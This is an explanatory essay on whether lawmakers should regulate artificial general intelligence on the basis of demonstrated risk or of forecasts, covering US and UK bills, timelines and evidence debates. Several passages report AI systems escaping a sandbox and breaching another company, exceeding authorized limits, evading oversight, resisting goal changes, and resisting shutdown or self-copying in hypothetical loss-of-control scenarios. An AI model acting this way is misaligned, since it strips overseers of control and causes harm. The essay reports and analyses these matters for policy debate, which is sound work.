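# Should lawmakers regulate artificial general intelligence on the basis of current AI science or of possible futures?

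## What the question means and where it came from

Lawmakers can write rules for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies already sell, whose faults researchers can measure, or for more capable systems that may come later, for which they have to rely on forecasts. The choice is hardest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. Some researchers and lawmakers want AGI law to wait until AI science has shown a danger. Others most fear a loss of human control over such systems. They argue that this might be impossible to undo, so a law that waited for it would come too late.

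The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

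### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in which systems they cover. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quotes alongside the company's recent announcements in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. This definition sets a high standard because a system must do most paid work better than people, not just as well.

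Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a small group of researchers in the 1990s, a lean time for the field, who wanted to build thinking machines when most of their colleagues thought the idea was crazy. They expected such machines to surpass humans one day, and they used "superintelligence" for an AI system that exceeds human ability across most kinds of mental work. Many people now conflate the two terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived with those models, so a law about AGI would apply to products that are already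 several years old.

Legislators also blur the line between AGI and superintelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and could potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, requires much less. According to their summary, a system qualifies if it either can match or exceed people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because "match or exceed" includes a machine that only equals a person, which is what most people mean by AGI, a ban on superintelligence in those words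 would also ban AGI.

The other two terms describe systems that already exist. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters usually substitute something they can count, such as the developer's revenue or the amount of computing used in training. Hawley and Blumenthal chose computing, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot.

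### The bill of 2017

On December 12, 2017, Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* in the US Congress. The bill defined AGI as "a notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". It defined narrow AI separately, as systems for specific uses such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition.

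Because the definition says "apparently", a court would not have to decide whether a machine really thinks. The phrase "notional future" is more troublesome because, read literally, it excludes every system that anyone has built. OpenAI's charter has no equivalent of the emotional and social test, which a system could fail even if it could do most of the world's paid work.

The bill would not have required developers to do anything. It would have had the Secretary of Commerce set up a committee to advise on both AGI and narrow AI and to report within 540 days. The committee would have had 19 voting members: five from research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labor. It could have revised the bill's definitions, which was sensible given how little anyone knew about AGI in 2017. Its subjects of study included job losses, biased algorithms, rural opportunity and whether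 AI would outpace consumer protection laws, but not loss of control over an advanced system. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) listed four concerns: the workforce, privacy, competitiveness and unbiased AI. Even this showed more concern about AI than the executive branch had. Quartz recalled in its account of the bill that the Treasury secretary had said in March that automation was not on the administration's radar screen.

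The bill died in committee in both chambers. LegiScan, a bill tracker, lists in *Votes* the last action on the House version as a referral to a subcommittee on May 22, 2018. Its *Bill Text* (2017) shows no action on the Senate version after the day it was introduced. If Congress had passed the bill that day, the committee's report would have been due in June 2019.

Eight years after the sponsors' attempt, Congress did create a committee to plan for AGI, this time inside the Pentagon. The provision, which became law in December 2025 and appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), directs senior defense officials to write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It uses the term four times without defining it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026 that the committee existed. The Pentagon was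 required to establish it by April 1 but not to announce that it had. Other members of Congress have meanwhile turned to bills that would bind companies, from the independent audits described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* to Sanders and Casar's ban.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now carry out long pieces of professional work across many fields. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city and draft a tax return by operating ordinary software, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking.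 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In November, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) described an urgent worldwide effort to deal with critical vulnerabilities that frontier models had found in the internet's core infrastructure. Models also help build their successors, as Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, confirmed in an interview covered in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Performance is still uneven. In September, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle environments,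 Astra reached 99.9% with a proprietary layer of software around the model but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software.

OpenAI has come very close to saying that Astra is AGI. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide. As Android Authority noted, the company has not officially called Astra AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was making a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as proof that the term had become marketing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, announced outright that AGI had arrived, as Kanchwala reported in *'AGI Has Arrived'*. But the president of the ARC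 Prize Foundation, which oversees ARC-AGI-3, said the foundation was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Kavukcuoglu still describes AGI as his laboratory's guiding ambition. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, write that superintelligence is still ahead of us in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30.

This episode should concern anyone drafting a statute, because the start date of a duty that took effect "when AGI arrives" would depend on whose definition a court adopted. The duty could have begun in September 2026 or years earlier, or it might not have begun yet.

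### Possibility, timing and justification

Whether AGI is possible, when it may arrive and what would justify a law now are separate questions, but people often argue as if answering one answers the others.

Possibility is the least disputed of them, at least among the researchers whom Musser interviewed. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer from the 1990s, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and sees no reason for machines to stop there. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, thinks that today's systems do not qualify because a truly intelligent machine should not need the whole internet to learn, but his objection gives no reason to think that a better machine is impossible.

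Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary widely and change quickly. Salib and Goldstein's law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* collects several. Altman expected AGI in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected it no earlier than 2026, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it could take years or even decades. The average forecast in a survey of thousands of AI researchers was 23 years, with a 10% chance of arrival within four. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis estimated five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 by October. An estimate that shrinks by more than half in ten months is a poor basis for either writing a date into law or assuming that there is plenty of time.

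Whether a law is justified depends on more than when AGI might arrive. It also depends on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it, how likely the harm is, how long a legislature needs to act, and what burdens the rule would impose in the meantime. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could oppose a new statute because existing liability law seems adequate, while someone who Expects it decades from now could want the statute immediately because competent institutions take years to build. The evidentiary standard, meaning how strong the evidence must be to justify a measure, can also reasonably vary with the measure. The sponsors of the 2017 bill could include a machine they called notional because they wanted only advice. Legislators should want much stronger evidence for the Sanders and Casar proposal, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years.

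### What people mean by current science

Calls for law to follow "current AI science" are similarly ambiguous. In the narrowest sense, the phrase means observed harm, such as the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During testing, its models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Used more broadly, the phrase also covers test results on existing models, even if no one was harmed. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authorized limits in almost half of the cases in its security evaluations, while Astra never did. OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. Only the first of these findings is reassuring about Astra, and predicting real-world harm from either one requires further argument.

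Some writers also count theory and projection as part of AI science. Salib and Goldstein, for example, model a conflict between people and an AGI whose goals differ from theirs. The company that owns the system has reason to shut it down or reprogram it, the system has reason to resist, and each side expects the other to act accordingly. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Nobody has observed such a conflict. The conclusion depends on premises about the AGI's goals and abilities, and Salib and Goldstein base some of these premises on tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals.

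So two legislators can agree that law should rest on science and still vote in opposite ways on the same bill, because one is waiting for observed harm and the other for test results. Hawley and Blumenthal clearly take the second position, since they want regulatory decisions made "on the basis of empirical testing". It helps to call a risk "demonstrated" if observed harm or tests on existing systems support it, and to call a future harm a "speculative scenario" if it depends on abilities or events not yet observed. A speculative scenario may still be likely, because the label describes only the kind of evidence behind it.

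### The positions

Some people would legislate only on the basis of demonstrated risk. They argue that existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do and that rules for imagined machines would delay real benefits. The roboticist Jeremy Straub made this case in The Conversation in 2017, and a counterpoint in Communications of the ACM made it under the name "permissionless innovation". Some add that researchers still struggle to make autonomous machines cooperate. Others, including Salib and Goldstein, would legislate before the harm appears. They argue that law built to hold people accountable will fail once machines act without human oversight, and that its replacement has to be in place before then. A third group takes a position between these two. Some in this group would use law to produce the missing evidence, as Hawley and Blumenthal would through compulsory testing. Others would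 pass a trigger law, whose stricter duties begin only when a stated test result, capability or event occurs.

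## The case for legislating from what AI science has shown

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper et al., 2025) criticizes people who want AI law to follow demonstrated risk, and describes them as a diverse coalition whose members mainly share a wish to avoid "highly committal policy" without compelling evidence. Some want no new AI statute, while others would require the largest AI companies to publish how they manage danger. Their case against legislating now for AGI has five independent parts: existing law already covers much of the harm, nobody can say precisely what an AGI law would apply to, nobody can calculate the risk, early rules are costly, and worry about AGI draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

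### Existing law

In 2017 Jeremy Straub, who builds software for teams of robots, argued against new AI rules, partly because existing law already binds people who make and use machines. The same year Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, asked lawmakers to regulate AI's tangible impacts. Under this approach, road-safety regulators would handle a crash by a self-driving car without having to decide how intelligent the car was.

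In Communications of the ACM, Adam Thierer and Andrea O'Sullivan describe how existing US law applies to AI. The Food and Drug Administration oversees AI in health care, the Securities and Exchange Commission monitors automated trading, the federal highway safety agency is responsible for autonomous vehicles, and the Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive practices. People harmed by a faulty algorithm can also sue, for example under product defect or contract law. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* reports that in January 2026 Google and Character.ai agreed to settle a wrongful death lawsuit from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used a role-playing chatbot heavily before he died by suicide. The settlement suggests that such suits can work, but it is limited evidence that existing law covers chatbots because there was no verdict.

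Old laws can also fit new technology badly. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026) compares the problem to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its latest models temporarily, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Existing law thus gave the government power over a frontier model, but through a less transparent and accountable process than a statute would normally provide. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose that Congress set up an expert agency instead. Congress evidently found existing law inadequate for sexual deepfakes, because in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images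 published without the subject's consent.

Thierer and O'Sullivan could consistently accept that act, because their recommendations leave room for "targeted, limited, legal measures for truly hard problems" and deepfakes had already harmed real people. Their position is weaker where a lawsuit would come too late to repair the harm. They partly acknowledge this by listing "killer robots" and other existential threats among the few applications that might need more serious control.

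### Defining the target

A law must define what it regulates, and AGI is hard to define. Thierer (2023) complains in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that people who warn of "AI risk" or "existential risk" often fail to define the terms precisely enough to regulate a computer system. The competing definitions of AGI, which Lindsay (2025) calls "all over the map" in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, are no easier to write into a statute.

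Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise an objection that better drafting would not fix. In *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, they sum up one from 2025 with the claim that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives the reasoning, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations then adopt the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades. If they are right, AGI will not arrive on a particular day by which a law has to be ready. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concluded from their argument that AGI safety laws would be premature now because they would aim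 at the wrong targets.

The argument from slow adoption has a gap, because an attacker does not have to wait for a hospital or a bank to reorganize its work around AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, who made the argument, have since pointed this out. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they therefore base their view of misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, which can change with a single model release.

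Drafters can also leave out the word AGI and write a duty that depends on training compute, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did, or on a test result. The evidence-based camp has a good objection to using compute. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a statement by 17 researchers including Narayanan, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) found "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in the US executive order on AI then in force. But this shows only that compute is a crude measure. A test of whether a model can break into a well-defended network measures a danger much more directly, and OpenAI already uses a standard of this kind when it rates a model "critical" for cybersecurity. Definition is therefore a much more serious problem for a ban on "superintelligence" than for a duty that depends on a measured ability.

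### Probabilities without data

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that legislators should not rely on any estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Advocates of early legislation often cite such estimates, and a figure of 10% within a few decades would be a strong reason to legislate. But Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic, and think all three fail.

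An insurer can price a driver's risk by induction because it has records of accidents among similar drivers. No comparable set of cases exists for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't learn from these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Deduction starts from a model of how the world works. It helps estimate the risk from asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

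That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero.

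Track records are little use for deciding whose judgment to trust about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always reports an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below ε = 1%, and so exaggerates the probability of every rarer event, in some cases by a factor of thousands. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G errs on only one question in a hundred, and each error barely affects its score. F's average lead is of order ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways of grading forecasts. Random variation in an average over N questions shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions (a hundred million) with the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

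Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough, which is still far more than a forecaster's record is likely to contain. The logarithmic score also penalizes errors unevenly. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure between a low and a high figure has reason to report the high one.

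Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and complement tools such as scenario planning. This is right for forecasts of AI's progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people can usefully predict benchmark results or economic effects. But the reply does not answer the thought experiment when the forecast is about extinction.

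Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would likely increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay raised a stronger objection, asking how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their argument also gives no reason to treat an unknown probability as small. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related objection, that one cannot group certain risks as "speculative" and then give the whole group low priority.

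Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining argument, which is about legitimacy, is better. They write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof. Meanwhile, they argue, governments should prefer policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The same reader reasonably asked whether those policies should also have to be good enough if the risk is high.

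### Marginal risk

Even if legislators cannot learn how likely a catastrophe is, they can ask how much an AI system adds to what people can already do, which is called its marginal risk. Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure it for a wide range of dangers, from scams to biological weapons, by comparing AI with existing technologies such as internet search engines. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, also appealed to marginal risk in 2024, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. The comparison helps correct misplaced alarm. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock may worry its testers, but it adds almost no risk if a search engine finds the same instructions in seconds.

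A frightening test result can mean something different when compared with what attackers can already do without the AI model. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match. Anyone can download these tools, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. An AI model that finds flaws should therefore be judged against what a hacker can already do with these tools. With biological weapons, a model may supply information, but the attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments can make these steps harder, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker used AI.

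However, measurements of marginal risk go out of date quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan published their comparison in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was rated "critical" and before the worldwide rush to repair flaws that frontier models had found. A policy based on their comparison would have been badly out of date within half a year.

The choice of baseline also matters. If a developer compares each model with the one before it, every release may add little risk while ten releases together add a great deal. Search engines are a better baseline because they do not change with each release. The method does not help with loss of control over AI. Without AI that risk would be zero, so all of it is marginal, and the legislator still has to ask how large it is.

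### What early rules cost

Thierer's alternative to early regulation is "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new abilities, with government stepping in mainly after something has gone wrong. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as holding a technology back until a regulator approves it. That is stricter than the usual version, under which a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Some of the proposals he attacks do fit his description, including one that would make AI systems unlawful by default and require developers to show that a system is harmless before releasing it.

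Thierer thinks this kind of caution has uncounted victims. He and O'Sullivan blame the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, in the early 1980s for as many as 15,000 deaths. Their main example is the driverless car. In 2016, 40,000 people died on American roads, and autonomous vehicles might prevent up to 90% of such deaths. They cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a research institute, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25% leads to 112,400. Thierer adds that rules against experimenting stop engineers from learning by trial and error, a harm that is harder to quantify. He thinks this happened to nuclear power and advanced aviation in the United States.

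Regulation can be harder on small developers because they can't spread the cost of lawyers and safety paperwork over billions of dollars of sales, as a large company can. Lawmakers can address much of this problem with thresholds for training compute or revenue that exempt small firms. But many small firms build on models trained by larger companies, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A rule against releasing open-weight models would affect these firms even if they were exempt from every other duty. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a government could persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

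The driverless car is a weak guide to AGI, though, because its purpose is narrow and the deaths it might prevent are on record. Nobody has comparable figures for AGI, since neither its benefits nor its dangers have been observed. Someone who rejects speculative harms as a reason for regulation cannot then object that regulation would delay speculative benefits. The argument about delayed benefits works best for systems already in use, such as software that helps doctors diagnose disease, where a badly drafted AGI law might delay benefits that researchers can measure.

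### Present harms and imagined ones

Mueller (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy article *Artificial General Intelligence*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Others in this camp accept that AGI is possible but also consider it a distraction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), AGI works as a thought exercise but diverts researchers and policymakers from better-defined goals that they could reach soon. The article cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of the experts prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The poll is weak support for a claim about law because it was about what researchers should work on, and people who fear AGI would give the same answer as people who think it is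 a fantasy.

There is also little evidence that one concern displaces the other in legislatures. Congress passed the Take It Down Act during the debate about AGI. As of May 2026 it had not passed even the measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this on the federal government's many veto points and elaborate procedures. If they are right, lawmakers who stopped talking about AGI would not get much more done about scams or biased algorithms.

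A more plausible worry is that fear produces bad laws. Rikki Schlott, who moderated a conversation with Etzioni in autumn 2026, quotes him in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* as "terrified" of what the democratic process does when it tries to regulate something people do not understand, particularly when cynical politicians feed the fear. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, with normal ill effects such as inequality.

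Recent events have made it harder to separate present harms from imagined ones. The Hugging Face breach harmed a real company, but it began with models getting out of a test environment, as many stories about dangerous AGI do. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, doubts that this has anything to do with extinction. He has suggested that something like AGI may already exist, but in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), an interview with Mounk, he ranks extinction by AI with an alien landing and calls it a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films. He says biological warfare, by contrast, is a danger that we really understand. Because he treats the arrival of AGI as separate from its danger, a law that took effect when AGI arrived would make little sense to him.

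### How much evidence is enough

Bommasani and colleagues issued their statement on September 24, 2024, during the dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that Representative Zoe Lofgren had opposed by letter. They mainly demand that the evidence for the risks meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They define neither phrase, so two people who accept the principle could still disagree about a particular bill.

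The rest of the statement is more concrete. The group asks for more research on risks, more transparency from developers, monitoring of harm after release, better technical and social defenses, and less division among AI researchers. It proposes four milestones:

1. a classification of the ways in which AI could cause harm
2. research on AI's marginal risk for each of them
3. a classification of the measures that governments could take
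4. a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions that may arise in society

The blueprint would help people who disagree about the future to agree on a response in advance. Its conditions for acting include "specific model capabilities" as well as demonstrated harms, so it does not require waiting until someone is hurt. The group also expects "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" in the near future and wants an early warning system for them as soon as possible. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, suspected at the time that many people who called for "evidence-based" policy were skeptical of catastrophic risk and meant that the law should leave it alone for now. Because the plan has no timetable, it is easy to use in that way, whatever its authors intend.

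By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors had responded to the criticism in a follow-up article. They acknowledge that tobacco companies once used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and that oil companies misled the public about climate change. They also point out that what counts as evidence varies by field. Health policy relies on trials and observational data, while economic policy also draws on theory and forecasts. On this basis they sort AI's risks into those that already cause harm, including scams, bias and privacy violations, and those with partial evidence, including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. They treat expert disagreement about the second group as a reason to produce evidence faster.

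The follow-up is also firmer about what governments should do. In 2024 the group listed questions about transparency for further study, but in 2025 it recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials. It also asked for incentives to test models before release, systems for reporting harm afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who probe models in good faith. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similarly broad view of evidence, counting modeling, simulation and adversarial testing alongside observed harm. Legislators who accept such evidence can act on a frontier model before it has harmed anyone.

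### The camp in 2026

Thierer's 2018 program, at one end of the range, relied on courts, insurance markets and industry self-regulation, with new statutes as a last resort. Etzioni has moved away from that position. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, reports on his debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who warns of AI catastrophe. They disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's models that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error, but agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Both also told Schlott that AI should be regulated. Etzioni still fears hasty law, so his view has changed more on whether companies can police themselves than on what good regulation looks like.

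In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) argues that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary government action. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan keep their framework but make it more precise. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that no one has yet demonstrated, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. This leaves room for some precaution. They regard export controls on chips as modest. They consider voluntary testing before release relatively mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

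Kapoor and Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI abilities from most people. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would therefore have to license releases and restrict open models, and it would need further powers as the technology advanced. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. They would instead work on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks, for example by paying people to find software flaws and testing the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids.

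A few months' delay may be worth more than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, since defenders rushing to repair critical systems can do a lot in that time. They accept that limiting access might help in the short run and that the transition will not be smooth by default. They also expect that governments that fail to invest in resilience will end up having to take extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

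## The case for legislating before the harm has been observed

People who want AGI law now mostly accept that nobody has observed the harm they fear most. They argue that with this kind of harm, the proof and the disaster would arrive together. Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said the same of climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use his words to argue for regulating AI. Their reasoning, which many others share, has five steps:

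1. Advanced AI could do extreme harm, up to human extinction.
2. People might be unable to undo the harm.
3. It might come with little warning.
4. Laws take years to pass, and treaties often take longer.
5. So a legislature that waits until it observes the harm will act too late.

The first four are empirical claims, and the fifth follows if they are true. The conclusion that Congress should legislate now requires two more premises. One is the value judgment that people should accept a sure loss today to reduce the chance of an irreparable one. The other, which advocates often leave out, is the empirical claim that a law passed now would reduce that chance.

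### Russell's testimony

In his 2023 *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that it was far better to "prepare now and then find we have plenty of time to spare" than to prepare too late.

Russell fears that people could lose control of AI. To achieve a badly specified objective, a machine could acquire resources, deceive people and stop them from interfering. He thinks language models are worse in this respect because they learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human goals that nobody can detect.

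A breakthrough can come suddenly, even after an expert has dismissed it. In a speech on September 11, 1933, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good warning against trusting an expert who says that something is impossible. It is much weaker evidence about how much time a legislature would have, since Szilard's idea took another 12 years and a huge industrial project to become a bomb.

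Russell also admitted that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. Nobody knew how to identify the earlier systems that might lead to them either, so a senator who accepted his whole argument would still not have known what to ban.

Russell's solution was to borrow a rule from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where a provider must show that a product meets set safety criteria before selling it. He proposed licensing AI providers and creating an agency that could write new rules without waiting for Congress. Providers would have to build in a working off switch and withdraw from the market any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. He called such requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

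A court could apply a rule against breaking into computers without deciding what AGI is. But Russell proposed that rule as a condition for staying on the market, and the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. A law based on his testimony would need to cover what developers do before they sell anything.

### How much warning legislators would get

Druzin and colleagues give several reasons why unplugging the machine, the usual answer to fears of irreversible harm, might fail. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal afterward. It might copy itself across the internet so that no single switch would stop it, or hide its abilities until it was too late to stop it. People might also have built it into power grids and the financial system, so that turning it off would itself be a disaster.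 These scenarios are speculative, and Druzin and colleagues accept that perhaps none of them will come true.

The claim about warning is the weakest of the four premises. It is true of a "fast takeoff", in which a system improves itself from below human level to far above it within months or even minutes. But the Hugging Face breach was a warning, and it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. If failures of control grow along with AI's abilities, legislators will probably see small failures before large ones.

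The argument can survive this objection in a different form, which requires only that a catastrophe follow a clear warning sooner than lawmakers can pass a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimates how soon that catastrophe could come. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation, so this is only one well-informed person's guess, but it can be checked against events by September 2027.

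Legislation is usually slower than that. Britain's government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in July 2024, and 18 months later it had published neither a draft bill nor a consultation. If Amodei's guess is even roughly right, a legislature that started work after the July breach probably started too late. If the interval is ten years, waiting for the warning does little harm. The two sides could make progress by debating these two lengths of time, a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

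### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first debate, on January 8, by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax wanted the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, and he feared that only about five years remained. On January 29, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium. Both thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, for its support.

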